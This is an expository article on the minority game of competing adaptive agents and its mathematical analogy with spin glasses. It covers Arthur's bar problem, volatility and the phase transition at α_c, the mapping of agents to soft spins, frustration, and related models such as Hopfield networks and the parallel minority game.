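# Spin-glass analogies for minority games: what frustration and replica analyses show about competing adaptive agents

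## The minority game and the spin glass

The minority game is a mathematical model of competition in which many agents repeatedly choose between two actions, and the agents on the less crowded side win each round. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, physicists at the University of Fribourg, introduced it in 1997 as a simplified version of a problem from economics. The usual example is a market, where it pays to sell when most people want to buy, but drivers choosing between two roads face a similar choice.

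In iron, neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of atoms favour the same direction and others favour opposite directions, at random, and at low temperature the atoms freeze into an irregular pattern. These materials have found no technological application (Sherrington, 2009, *Physics and Complexity*), but their theory has spread into optimisation, neural networks and biology. From the late 1990s physicists also applied it to the minority game.

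### Arthur's bar problem

The minority game grew out of a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) asked how 100 people would decide each week, without consulting one another, whether to go to the bar, where the music is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They know only the attendance in past weeks, and each person goes only if they expect fewer than 60 people to be there.

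In this problem, any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and fill the bar, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. Arthur, an economist, concluded that people cannot deduce an answer and have to learn by trial. In his simulations, each person received a random set of simple predictors (6, 12 or 23, for example). One predictor repeated last week's attendance, another averaged the last four weeks, and another looked for a five-week cycle. Each person acted on whichever of their predictors had been most accurate so far.

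Average attendance always converged to 60. About 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 and about 60% forecast fewer, though the predictors in each group kept changing. Arthur pointed out that this split is a Nash equilibrium of the forecasting game, in which no player gains by deviating alone, but he thought it would be hard to give an exact argument for why the agents reach it. Zambrano (2004) later computed the equilibria in which people randomise and analysed how Arthur's learning procedure relates to them.

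### The rules of the game

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, moved the threshold to one half, which made the two choices symmetrical, and replaced the attendance figures with a record of only which side had won. The second change makes the public information finite, so one can list every situation an agent may face.

An odd number N of agents play. In each round agent i takes an action a_i, either +1 or −1, and the total A is the sum of all the actions. The agents in the minority win, so if A is positive, those who chose −1 win. The agents see the winning sides of the last M rounds, so there are P = 2^M possible histories. A strategy is a fixed table that prescribes an action for each history. With M = 3 a table has 8 rows and there are 256 possible tables; with M = 5 there are more than four billion. Before the first round each agent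 draws a few tables at random, two in the standard game, and keeps them throughout.

After every round, each strategy's score changes by −a × A, where a is the action the strategy prescribed for the current history, whether or not the agent used the strategy. In the next round, each agent uses its better-scoring table, choosing at random if the scores tie. Challet and Zhang originally gave one point for a correct prediction regardless of the margin. The linear version, which Yeung and Zhang (2008) describe in *Minority Games*, has the same qualitative behaviour and makes the mathematics easier. In the linear version, the agents' payoffs in a round add up to −A², so the group as a whole loses in every round.

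### Three rounds by hand

With three agents and a memory of one round, the two possible histories are "+1 won last" and "−1 won last". In this example, the agents have drawn the strategies in the table below at random, +1 won last, and all scores are zero.

| Agent | Strategy | Action if +1 won last | Action if −1 won last | Score after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
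| 1 | a | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | b | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | a | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| 2 | b | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | a | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | b | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

In round 1 every agent's strategies are tied. Suppose the coin picks strategy a for agents 1 and 2, so both play +1. Agent 3 plays −1 under either strategy. The total is A = +1, so agent 3 wins. Every strategy that prescribed −1 gains a point, and every one that prescribed +1 loses a point.

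In round 2 the history is "−1 won last". Agents 1 and 2 have switched to strategy b and play −1 and +1 respectively. Agent 3's strategies are still tied, and a coin toss selects strategy a, so it plays −1. This makes A = −1, so agent 2 wins.

Round 3 has the same history as round 1. All three agents now favour strategy b, and all three of those tables prescribe −1. The agents favour them largely because −1 was the right choice in round 1. The total is −3, so nobody wins. Strategies that prescribed −1 lose three points, so agents 1 and 2 will switch back.

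The average of A² over the three rounds is (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.7, while three people tossing coins would average exactly 3. Three rounds are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the crowding in round 3 is the mechanism that makes large populations do badly.

### Volatility against memory

The volatility σ² is the average of A² over a long run. With linear payoffs it equals the agents' total loss per round, as Galla, Mosetti and Zhang note in *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*. The natural benchmark is a population whose agents ignore their strategy tables and toss coins. Each action then has variance 1, and because independent variances add, σ² = N and σ²/N = 1. Agents have coordinated if σ²/N is below 1, and would have lost less by choosing at random if it is above 1. The lowest possible value is 1/N, reached when A = ±1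 in every round, which is the most even split an odd number of agents allows.

Challet and Zhang had already seen fluctuations shrink as memory grew from 6 to 8 to 10 rounds in a population of 1,001 agents with five strategies each. Savit, Manuca and Riolo showed the full pattern in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. They simulated populations of 11 to 1,001 agents with two strategies each, generally for 10,000 rounds, and repeated each setting with fresh random strategies. For 101 agents, they ran 32 games at each memory length. At short memory, the volatility was far above the coin-tossing level and varied widely from game to game. It fell below that level as memory lengthened, reached a minimum at a memory of M = 6, and then rose slowly back towards the coin-tossing level.

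Their more useful finding was that the values of σ²/N from different populations fall on nearly one curve when plotted against the information ratio α = P/N, so N and M matter almost entirely through this ratio. (Savit and colleagues counted the agents on one side instead of the difference between the sides, so coin-tossing corresponds to 1/4 on their scale.) At small α, σ²/N is proportional to 1/α. For a fixed short memory, the typical imbalance therefore grows in proportion to N, whereas with coin-tossing it would grow only as the square root of N.

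Savit and colleagues put the minimum near α = 0.5, as does Moro, in *The Minority Game*, from simulations with 101 to 701 agents. Analytical work gives a critical point α_c ≈ 0.3374, and Yeung and Zhang report that with finer resolution the minimum lies at about that value. The two figures are compatible because memory is a whole number of rounds in the original game, so with 101 agents α jumps from 0.32 at M = 5 to 0.63 at M = 6. The critical point also depends on the number of strategies. By the approximate formula that Yeung and Zhang quote, it is about 1.8 for five strategies, which places all three of Challet and Zhang's original memory lengths on the falling part of the curve. This explains why longer memory looked like a plain advantage in their first simulations.

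As a control, Manuca, Li and colleagues gave each agent only one strategy in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, so that no agent could switch. The volatility then scattered around the coin-tossing value at every memory length, with no deep minimum and no steep rise. Choosing between strategies therefore makes the population better than chance at intermediate α and much worse than chance at small α.

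The bad regime works like round 3 above. When there are many agents relative to histories, their strategies cover nearly all possible responses. Suppose +1 wins after some history. The strategies that prescribed +1 gain points, and when the same history returns, an agent plays −1 only if both of its strategies prescribe it. If that last result alone decides how agents rank their strategies, about three quarters of them play +1 and lose. Both kinds of strategy have then won once, so the preference disappears and the cycle can start again. The agents make these mistakes together because they share the same few histories. This applies when each agent's two strategies start with equal scores. Sherrington, in *The Minority Game*, reports that a strong initial preference for one strategy suppresses the oscillation and most of the excess volatility.

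At large α, each table has so many rows that a choice that helps the group after one history is as likely as not to hurt it after another, and the agents' behaviour approaches independent guessing.

Savit and colleagues also found that the information in the public record changes near the minimum. With 101 agents and M = 4, each side won about half the time after every four-round history, so agents could not use the record to predict the winner. At M = 6, some histories favoured one side, and some agents won more than half their rounds. The predictability H measures this bias by taking the average of A after each history, squaring it, and averaging the squares over histories. H is zero below α_c and positive above it, which is why physicists describe the game as having two phases.

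### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

The original spin glasses are alloys, such as gold with some of its atoms replaced by iron. Each iron atom carries a small magnetic moment, or spin. The distance between two iron atoms determines whether their interaction favours parallel or opposite spins. Since the iron atoms sit at random places and do not move, their interactions are random but fixed. Physicists call this quenched disorder.

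In the retrospective *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025), David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick trace the modern theory to two papers of 1975, one by Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson and the other their own. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model drops the geometry of the alloy. It has N spins, each with a value s_i of +1 or −1, and every pair of spins has a coupling J_ij drawn independently at random. The energy of an arrangement is

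E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs. A pair with a positive coupling lowers the energy when its spins agree, and a pair with a negative coupling lowers it when they differ.

Sherrington explains the formula with a college dean who has to divide students between two dormitories. Some pairs of students want to live together and others want to live apart. The couplings are the preferences, the spins are the dormitory assignments, and the energy is the total dissatisfaction. The ground state is the arrangement with the lowest energy. For 100 students there are more than 10^30 arrangements, and no known method finds the ground state quickly in every case.

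Temperature measures how weakly the system favors low-energy arrangements. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(−E/T). If one arrangement has an energy 2 units above another, it is about 0.14 times as likely at T = 1 and about 0.00005 times as likely at T = 0.2. At zero temperature, the system is always in its ground state. In the dean's case, T measures how carelessly the dean follows the students' wishes.

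Each spin in this model interacts with every other, and its neighbours have no special role. All that matters to spin i is one number, the sum of J_ij s_j over all the other spins. Physicists call this a mean-field interaction. It usually makes a model much easier to solve in the limit of large N, because the individual influences blend into a statistical average. (The couplings have a typical size of 1/√N, so that this sum stays of ordinary size as N grows.)

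Below a critical temperature the spins freeze, and their state then depends on how the sample was prepared. In the standard experiment, which Sherrington describes in *Spin Glasses*, one measures the susceptibility, the magnetisation that a weak magnetic field produces. Cooling the sample with the field already on gives a higher value than cooling it first and then switching the field on, even though the final temperature and field are the same. Above the critical temperature the order makes no difference. A system is ergodic if its long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting point, so a spin glass at low temperature is not ergodic. The common picture is a landscape with many valleys, in which the system stays in whichever valley its preparation led it to.

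### Three proposed likenesses

Savit and colleagues drew the comparison from simulations. At small α, games that differed only in the random assignment of strategies had very different volatilities, much as two samples of the same alloy differ with the placement of their impurities. They made the comparison cautiously, and thought both phases of the game had glassy features, especially the crowded one.

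Galla's lecture slides from about 2006, *Statistical physics of agent-based systems*, show the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick energy beside three testable claims about what the minority game shares with it: frustration, quenched disorder and mean-field interaction.

Quenched disorder is the safest part of the analogy. The agents' strategies are drawn at random once and stay fixed while the scores change. But Sherrington and Kirkpatrick drew each coupling independently, whereas the game's couplings have to be derived from the agents' strategy tables. Since an agent uses the same tables against everybody, its couplings to different opponents cannot be wholly independent.

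Galla uses "frustration" to mean that not everybody can win. In a magnet, it means that no arrangement of the spins satisfies all the pairwise interactions at once, and it disappears if every coupling is positive. The minority rule prevents everyone from winning at once whatever tables the agents hold, random or not, so it is debatable whether the two ideas are the same.

The rules directly support the claim that the interaction is mean-field, since every agent reacts to the same history and the same total A. Sherrington calls the game "manifestly mean-field" for this reason. The magnet differs slightly because each spin responds to its own weighted sum, while the agents share a single total and respond to it differently because their tables differ.

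Moro adds a caution that applies to all three. In the original game, past outcomes feed back into the information on which agents act, which is unusual in statistical mechanics. Nothing guarantees in advance that a population of learners relaxes to equilibrium, the condition in which the formula exp(−E/T) describes a system.

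## How agents are rewritten as spins

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model starts from an energy formula, but the minority game starts from scoring rules, which need not correspond to any energy. De Martino and Marsili point out in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* that self-interested agents in general have no single function that they all minimise. Agents in the minority game do minimise one, the predictability H, at least when they learn slowly.

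Challet and Marsili rewrote the agents as spins in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* (1999). Challet, Marsili and Zecchina identified the function a year later in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*.

### One spin per agent

Take an agent with two strategies and one of the P information states, labelled μ. In that state the two tables prescribe either the same action or opposite actions. Challet and Marsili separate the two cases by splitting the strategies into a common part ω and a difference ξ:

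ω_i^μ = (first action + second action) / 2

ξ_i^μ = (first action − second action) / 2

Where the tables agree, ω is the shared action and ξ is 0. Where they disagree, ω is 0 and ξ is the first strategy's action. Let the spin s_i be +1 when agent i uses its first strategy and −1 when it uses its second. Its action is then ω_i^μ + s_i ξ_i^μ in both cases, and adding up over all agents gives

A^μ = Ω^μ + Σ ξ_i^μ s_i,

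where Ω^μ is the sum of the common parts. It is the imbalance that comes from agents who have no choice in state μ, and learning cannot change it. With random tables, about half the agents have no choice in any given state.

A game with three agents and two information states is small enough to work through in full. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for state 1 and the second is for state 2.

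| Agent | First strategy | Second strategy | ω | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1 | 0, +1 | +1, 0 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| 3 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | 0, +1 |

Agent 3 must play −1 in state 1, and agent 1 must play +1 in state 2. The totals are therefore

A¹ = −1 + s₁ + s₂ and A² = 1 − s₂ + s₃.

An agent that switches between its strategies has no fixed s_i, but it has an average one. This average is the soft spin m_i, which is 0.4 for an agent that uses its first strategy 70% of the time. Replacing each s_i by m_i gives the average imbalance in state μ. Writing avg for the mean over the states, the predictability becomes

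H = avg[(Ω + Σ ξ_i m_i)²] = avg(Ω²) + 2 Σ h_i m_i + Σ J_ij m_i m_j,

with h_i = avg(Ω ξ_i) and J_ij = avg(ξ_i ξ_j), where the last sum runs over all i and j. This has the form of a magnet's energy. The number h_i acts like a magnetic field on spin i alone, and J_ij couples two spins.

In the example, J₁₂ = ½ because the first strategies of agents 1 and 2 both prescribe +1 in state 1. H therefore tends to be lower when one of them uses its first strategy and the other its second. J₂₃ = −½ because the first strategies of agents 2 and 3 oppose each other in state 2, and J₁₃ = 0 because agents 1 and 3 never have a choice in the same state. The field on agent 2 is −1, which favours its first strategy because that strategy plays against the fixed bias in both states.

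The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick formula, unlike this one, has a minus sign in front of the sum, so a positive J_ij here corresponds to a negative coupling in the magnet. The game also differs in coupling each agent to itself through J_ii, the fraction of states in which its two tables disagree. In a magnet whose spins are always +1 or −1, this term would be constant because s_i² is always 1. With soft spins, m_i² can vary, and the self-coupling matters a good deal.

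### Why slow learning lowers H

Challet and colleagues modify the game of the previous section. They draw the information state at random in every round instead of using the record of past winners. Their agents also choose between strategies at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Γ × score), where Γ is the learning rate. As Γ grows, this approaches the original rule of always using the better-scoring strategy. After each round, a strategy's score changes by −a × A / P instead of −a × A.

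Let d_i be half the difference between the scores of agent i's first and second strategies. The soft spin is m_i = tanh(Γ d_i), an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. A round in state μ changes d_i by −ξ_i^μ A^μ / P. If Γ is small, the agents' habits hardly change while every state comes up many times, so only the average of these changes matters. Over P rounds d_i moves on average by

−avg[ξ_i (Ω + Σ ξ_j m_j)].

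Differentiating H with respect to m_i gives the same expression multiplied by −2. The scores therefore always drift in the direction that lowers H. If τ measures time in units of P rounds,

dm_i/dτ = −(Γ/2)(1 − m_i²) ∂H/∂m_i,

and consequently

dH/dτ = −(Γ/2) Σ (1 − m_i²)(∂H/∂m_i)².

The right-hand side is never positive, so H can only fall or stay constant. Agents lower H without aiming to, because they weaken regularities by trying to profit from them. If +1 tends to win in some state, strategies that prescribe +1 there gain points and agents use them more, which makes +1 win less often.

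The analogy with a magnet relaxing towards low energy is imperfect even here. Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington note in *Correlated adaptation of agents in a simple market* that in an ordinary mechanical system, the force on a variable is the slope of the energy with respect to that variable. In the game, the scores change according to the slope with respect to the spins, which are functions of the scores. This mismatch produces the factor 1 − m_i², which makes an agent with a strong preference slow to change its habits.

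In the three-agent game,

H = ½[(−1 + m₁ + m₂)² + (1 − m₂ + m₃)²].

H is zero when both brackets are zero, which happens along the line m₁ = 1 − m₂, m₃ = m₂ − 1, with m₂ from 0 to 1. If all scores start equal, every m_i is 0 and H is 1. Slow learning then moves the agents to about m₁ = 0.36, m₂ = 0.64 and m₃ = −0.36, where H is zero and the drift stops.

H is an average of squares, so its surface is a single bowl, possibly with a flat bottom like this line. It does not have the many separate valleys of a spin glass.

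### Predictability and losses

The volatility σ², which is the agents' total loss, is a different quantity. In a given state the average of A² equals the square of the average of A plus the variance of A. The squared averages make up H. If the agents choose independently, the variance is the sum of their separate variances, and a spin with average m_i has variance 1 − m_i². Therefore

σ² = H + Σ avg(ξ_i²)(1 − m_i²).

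Part of the loss comes from regularities that nobody has exploited, and the rest comes from the agents' own switching. Learning acts directly only on the first part.

On the line where H = 0 in the example, the formula gives σ² = 1 + 2m₂ − 2m₂². This is 1 at either end and 1.5 in the middle, compared with 3 for coin tossing. Agents that start with equal scores stop at about 1.46, close to the maximum on the line. At the end m₂ = 0, agent 1 always uses its first strategy, agent 3 always uses its second and agent 2 tosses a coin, so the total is +1 or −1 in every round, the smallest imbalance possible. Because H is the same along the whole line, slow learning does not tend to move the agents towards that end.

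The agents can also leave a combination of strategies that already makes their total loss as small as possible. Of the eight ways for the three agents to settle on one strategy each, five reach this minimum, σ² = 1. In one of the five, every agent uses its first strategy and A is +1 in both states. Agent 1 loses in state 1, where its second strategy prescribes −1 and so earns a point. But if agent 1 had played −1, the total would have been −1 and it would still have lost. The scores don't account for an agent's effect on the total, so agent 1 starts to drift towards a strategy that would not have helped it.

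In terms of the soft spins, σ² and H differ only in the self-couplings: where H has J_ii m_i², σ² has the constant J_ii. In 1999 Challet and Marsili compared the game to a spin system with σ² as its energy, and remarked that the exact function would be very similar. The small difference has large consequences because σ², unlike H, is not convex and has many separate minima.

In a large random game two tables disagree in about half the states, so avg(ξ_i²) is close to ½ and

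σ² ≈ H + (N/2)(1 − Q),

where Q is the average of m_i². When the agents choose between their own strategies by coin toss, the fixed biases contribute N/2 to this and their choices another N/2. Once H has fallen to zero, the formula puts σ² at N/2 or less.

That contradicts simulations of the original game at small α, where the volatility is far above N. The discrepancy comes from assuming that agents choose independently. In *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, Marsili and Challet add a third term for fluctuations that agents share. They find that this term vanishes above α_c at any learning rate Γ, but below α_c it vanishes only as Γ goes to zero. The two-part formula is therefore reliable above α_c, but in the crowded phase below α_c it holds only for slow learners.

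### Broken symmetry and frozen agents

In their 1999 simulations, Challet and Marsili used memories of 5, 6 and 7 rounds and the original rule that agents always follow their better strategy. They found that the record of past results begins to predict the winning action at α_c ≈ 0.34. They described this change as the breaking of a symmetry, because the rules treat the two actions alike but above α_c one action can win more often than the other after a given history. An outsider with a suitable strategy could profit from the difference.

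The comparison with a magnet is loose here because iron has no preferred direction until its atoms align, whereas in the game the random draw of strategies creates the biases Ω^μ before the first round. If there are enough agents, their adaptation cancels these biases and produces the symmetric phase. By a rough count, H = 0 imposes P conditions on the N soft spins, and these conditions are easier to satisfy when N is larger.

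Some patterns remain even when the predictability H is zero. Crowding at small α tends to make the winning side alternate from one occurrence of a history to the next, which H does not capture because it averages over all occurrences. Challet and Marsili found that above α_c the same side tends to win again when a history recurs. They concluded that such a market is free of exploitable patterns only at α_c.

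The transition also shows in the agents' behavior. If one of an agent's strategies keeps outscoring the other on average, the gap between their scores grows steadily until the agent always uses the same strategy. Challet and Marsili call such an agent frozen. An agent's own action works against freezing, because it adds to the crowd on whichever side the agent chooses. The agent freezes only if the combined pull of the field and the other agents, h_i + Σ_{j≠i} J_ij m_j, is larger in absolute value than J_ii, which is about ½. Agents below this threshold keep switching, because each strategy looks better when they are not using it.

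For large α, where agents hardly affect one another, Challet and Marsili estimated that the share of frozen agents falls as exp(−α/2). Their simulations also showed an exponential fall, but a slower one, exp(−0.37α). As α decreases to α_c, the share appears to drop abruptly to zero, and below α_c no agent is frozen.

### What the derivation needs

The argument so far has assumed two strategies per agent, payoffs linear in A, random information, slow learning and a large population.

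The assumption that each agent has only two strategies is the easiest to drop. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina describe an agent with any number of strategies by how often it uses each one. A single spin no longer describes the agent, but the energy H still falls as the agents learn. Their proof works for any set of strategy tables. The tables need to be random only later, for computing the typical minimum of H in a large game.

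The assumption of linear payoffs is harder to relax. For other payoffs that favour the minority, including the original one point per correct prediction, Marsili and Challet obtain a more complicated function whose minimum gives the agents' long-run habits. This function depends on the size of the fluctuations, σ² − H, which in turn depends on the minimum, so the two have to be found together. They also treat the fluctuations as normally distributed and equally large in every state.

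Random information can follow any fixed distribution over the states, as long as averages over the states use the same weights. If the agents read the real history, their actions determine how often each state occurs, so the distribution is no longer given in advance. In simulations, this changes the collective behaviour only a little.

The assumption of slow learning caused a dispute. Challet and colleagues argued that in a large population the fluctuations in the scores average out over the P rounds, leaving only the smooth descent. Garrahan and colleagues derived equations in which the fluctuations remain as large as the drift no matter how many agents there are. Marsili and Challet accepted that the fluctuations remain, but showed that the conclusion about H requires weaker assumptions than the original argument had claimed.

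The argument uses only long-run averages. For each agent, there are two possibilities. Either the gap between its scores stays bounded, so the gap's average drift and the slope of H with respect to m_i are both zero, or the agent is frozen at m_i = +1 or −1, and H would fall further only if m_i could pass that limit. For a bowl-shaped function with every m_i between −1 and 1, these are exactly the conditions for a minimum. The averages m_i therefore minimise H at any learning rate, although H falls steadily from moment to moment only in the limit of slow learning.

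This version of the argument still relies on the approximation that the noise has the same strength in every state and at all times. Marsili and Challet could not prove this in general, though it agreed with their simulations, even for the original rule. Below α_c there is more than one minimum, and the one the agents reach can depend on Γ and on their initial scores.

When learning is very slow, the descent occurs even in a small population, which is why the three-agent example works. A large population is needed to replace avg(ξ_i²) by ½ and to reduce the game to the single parameter α.

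The mapping also extends beyond the standard game. *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (2026) derives an energy for agents who receive their payoffs in smaller groups, and recovers α_c ≈ 0.3374 when one group contains all the agents. In *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game* (2026), agents spread over many locations, and the penalty for crowding becomes an energy with random couplings and random fields. This energy has many local minima, where agents can get stuck far from the best arrangement.

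### The same couplings in memory networks

Physicists already knew couplings of the form avg(ξ_i ξ_j) from the Hopfield model of 1982, a neural network that stores memories. Each memory is a pattern ξ^μ of +1s and −1s across the neurons, and the couplings are sums of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ over the stored patterns. The couplings enter the energy with a minus sign, so the energy falls when the network's state lines up with a pattern, and the network settles into a memory.

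In the minority game, each information state μ supplies a pattern that lists the effect of every agent's choice in that state. Lining up with a pattern raises H, the opposite of its effect on the energy in Hopfield's model. *Statistical mechanics of the majority game*, by Kozłowski and Marsili, restores Hopfield's sign by rewarding the majority. Its agents maximise H, and all of them freeze. When there are few states per agent, a large part of the population can end up acting together in one state, which corresponds mathematically to recalling a memory. Apart from a scale factor, the majority game's energy differs from Hopfield's only in that its patterns can contain zeros, where an agent's tables agree, and it includes random fields.

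In *Response Functions Improving Performance in Analog Attractor Neural Networks* (1994), Brunel and Zecchina studied a problem that more closely resembles the minority game. When a network recalls one memory, the others interfere. Brunel and Zecchina looked for neural activities that minimise the sum of the squared overlaps with the other memories, and allowed each activity to take any value within fixed bounds, like a soft spin. Below a certain number of memories per neuron, the minimum is zero and the solutions form one connected set. Above that number, the minimum is positive. H behaves the same way on either side of α_c, with information states in place of memories and agents in place of neurons, and Challet and colleagues used Brunel and Zecchina's method.

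Brunel and Zecchina's problem and the minority game avoid a trivial minimum in different ways. Brunel and Zecchina fix the average activity, because otherwise the minimum would be a silent network. In the minority game, the biases Ω^μ rule out the trivial minimum. If every agent's second strategy is the exact opposite of its first, there are no common parts, all the fields h_i are zero, and H is already zero when every agent chooses between its strategies by coin toss. Agents who start with equal scores then have no systematic drift. In Challet and Marsili's simulations of this case, the volatility was at least N at every α, and Garrahan and colleagues found the same in a version with continuous actions. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick and Hopfield models, by contrast, the couplings alone are enough to bring the energy below that of random spins.

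## What frustration means in the game

Galla and colleagues call the minority game frustrated because not everybody can win. In a magnet, however, frustration is a property of the couplings, and one can test for it by multiplying their signs. Some versions of the game are frustrated by that test, but frustration alone does not make a game behave like a spin glass.

### The frustrated triangle

The French physicist Gérard Toulouse gave frustration its exact definition in 1977. When two spins have a negative coupling, the pair is satisfied if they differ. If all three pairs in a group of three spins have negative couplings, no arrangement satisfies every pair. For example, if spin 1 is +1 and spin 2 is −1, spin 3 has to equal one of them. Six of the eight arrangements leave one pair unsatisfied, and the two in which all spins are equal leave three.

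Under Toulouse's test, a closed loop of couplings is frustrated if the product of their signs is negative. A triangle with two negative couplings and one positive is not frustrated, because the two spins that prefer to agree can both oppose the third. A ring of four spins whose neighbours prefer to differ is not frustrated either, because the spins can alternate.

Random couplings can also be free of frustration. If each spin has a random label ε_i, either +1 or −1, and J_ij = ε_i ε_j, then the product of the couplings around any loop contains each label twice and is always positive. All pairs are satisfied when every spin equals its label.

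In the game's energy H, a positive coupling J_ij makes two agents prefer to differ, so a loop of agents is frustrated if it contains an odd number of positive couplings.

### Losers and conflicts of interest

The agents' payoffs add up to −A² in each round, so not everybody can win. The group can lose in this way even without frustration, for example when every agent has only one strategy and there are no spins or couplings.

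Frustration can also occur in a majority game, which the group wins because the payoffs add up to +A². Suppose there are three agents and three information states. Each agent's first strategy prescribes −1 in one state, a different one for each agent, and +1 in the other two. Its second strategy prescribes the opposite in every state. Every pair then has J_ij = −1/3. Majority players raise H instead of lowering it, so each pair prefers that one agent use its first strategy and the other its second, and the three agents form Toulouse's triangle.

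The literature mixes these meanings. Sherrington (2008), in *Complex Cooperative Behaviour in Range-Free Frustrated Many-Body Systems*, defines frustration as an incompatibility between different ordering tendencies, which covers the triangle. In games, he says, it arises when "not all can 'win'". *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* uses "frustration" to mean the variance of the imbalance within a group of agents, a local version of volatility.

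Other authors use "frustration" for a conflict between an agent's interest and the group's. Spins in a magnet have no such conflict. Two spins share the energy of their coupling, so a spin that lowers its own energy by flipping lowers the total by the same amount. In a spin glass, a series of such flips can still end in an arrangement that no single flip improves, even though another arrangement has much lower energy.

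### Frustration without disorder

In the simplest minority game there is one information state, and every agent chooses freely between +1 and −1. For definite choices,

H = (Σ s_i)² = N + 2 Σ s_i s_j,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. Every pair prefers to differ, so every triangle is frustrated. With 101 agents the best possible split is 51 to 50, and even this leaves 2,500 of the 5,050 pairs unsatisfied.

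The game is still easy to solve. Whenever the imbalance is 3 or more, any member of the majority lowers H by changing sides, so the agents cannot get stuck at a poor arrangement. With 101 agents there are about 4 × 10^29 ground states, or 16% of all arrangements, but these are just the ways to divide 101 interchangeable agents into groups of 51 and 50. Sherrington points out that models in which everything interacts with everything were long considered fairly trivial, and that they become complex when quenched disorder and frustration occur together.

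With only one information state, random strategies do not change much. Agents whose two strategies prescribe the same action contribute a fixed imbalance. For the others, J_ij = ξ_i ξ_j, the labelled pattern described above, except that here a positive coupling makes agents prefer to differ. Renaming each agent's strategies so that the first always prescribes +1 removes the randomness from the couplings. Disorder that no renaming can remove requires several information states.

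### Why the standard game has no valleys

With many information states, each J_ij is an average of many random products and is about as likely to be positive as negative. About half of all triangles are then frustrated, as in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. H is still convex, as the previous section noted.

Three agents who choose freely between +1 and −1 are enough to show why. In terms of their soft spins,

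H = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)² = m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + 2(m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃).

H is at least 1 if each agent commits to a side, but 0 if all three toss coins. The pair terms alone are lowest when two agents oppose the third, where they sum to −2, compared with 0 when everyone tosses a coin. The squared terms, which come from each agent's coupling to itself, are lowest when everyone tosses a coin, and they outweigh the pair terms. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick energy has no squared terms and is linear in each spin separately, so allowing intermediate values would not lower its minimum.

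The same holds for any set of tables, because H is an average of squares of linear functions of the m_i. Halfway between two combinations of soft spins, H is at most the average of its values at those combinations, so no ridge can separate two minima. Galla and colleagues cite frustration as one reason nobody can calculate the game's statistics exactly for a particular set of tables. Finding the lowest H for those tables is much easier, since a computer only has to move downhill. In the volatility σ² the squared terms cancel, and the conflicts between pairs have their full effect.

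### Counting conditions

Reaching H = 0 means satisfying P conditions, one for each information state, with N soft spins. If only these numbers mattered, as in the previous section's rough count, a large population could reach H = 0 whenever P is smaller than N, that is, for any α below 1.

The transition comes much earlier because the soft spins cannot go beyond −1 and 1. A frozen agent is at one of these limits and cannot help to cancel the remaining imbalances. Galla and De Martino (2007), in *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, therefore count only the agents who still switch. If a share φ is frozen, (1 − φ)N agents can still adjust, and H can reach zero only if 1 − φ is larger than α. The critical point then satisfies

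α_c = 1 − φ(α_c).

Since α_c is about 0.34, about 66% of agents must be frozen as α approaches the transition from above. In a population of 1,000, that leaves about 337 unfrozen agents to satisfy 337 conditions.

Above α_c, the agents cannot meet the conditions that all the information states impose, which fits Sherrington's broad definition of frustration. The conflict is among the states, each of which involves the whole population, so it cannot be detected by examining triangles of agents. Sherrington describes a similar threshold in satisfiability problems, which ask whether many logical clauses can all be true at once, and where the ratio of clauses to variables corresponds to α. Those problems also have a range of ratios in which solutions exist but are hard to find. The minority game has no such range, because moving downhill on H reaches zero whenever zero is possible.

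The count assumes that all agents respond to the same total A, and Galla and De Martino tested what happens when they do not. In one of their games, each agent corrects A for the effect of its own action. The corrections are drawn individually between −1 and 0, so agents exaggerate their effect. If all agents do this, H stays positive at every α. But if any fixed share of agents, however small, responds to the uncorrected total, H is again zero over a range of α that shrinks with the share. Galla and De Martino's simulations agreed with this calculation. With positive corrections, where agents discount their own effect, a different transition occurs first.

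### The parallel minority game

A newer version of the game looks more like a spin glass. In *Parallel Minority Game and it's application in movement optimization during an epidemic*, Biswas and Mandal (2020) considered N agents and D sites, where each agent can use only two of the sites. Each agent wants to be at the less crowded of its two, like a person who could spend an epidemic either near work or in their hometown. The agents have no strategy tables or information states, and only decide whether to stay or switch. Their pairs of sites overlap, so one agent's move affects others who share one of its sites but have a different alternative.

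Biswas and Mandal noticed that some agents lose even when the group does as well as it can. When the populations are as even as possible, half the sites hold one more agent each than the other half, and an agent whose two sites are both fuller ones cannot win. In simulations with four sites, the populations gathered at 50 and 51, but some agents remained locked into losing this way. This is another reason not everybody can win, and it does not depend on whether the couplings are frustrated.

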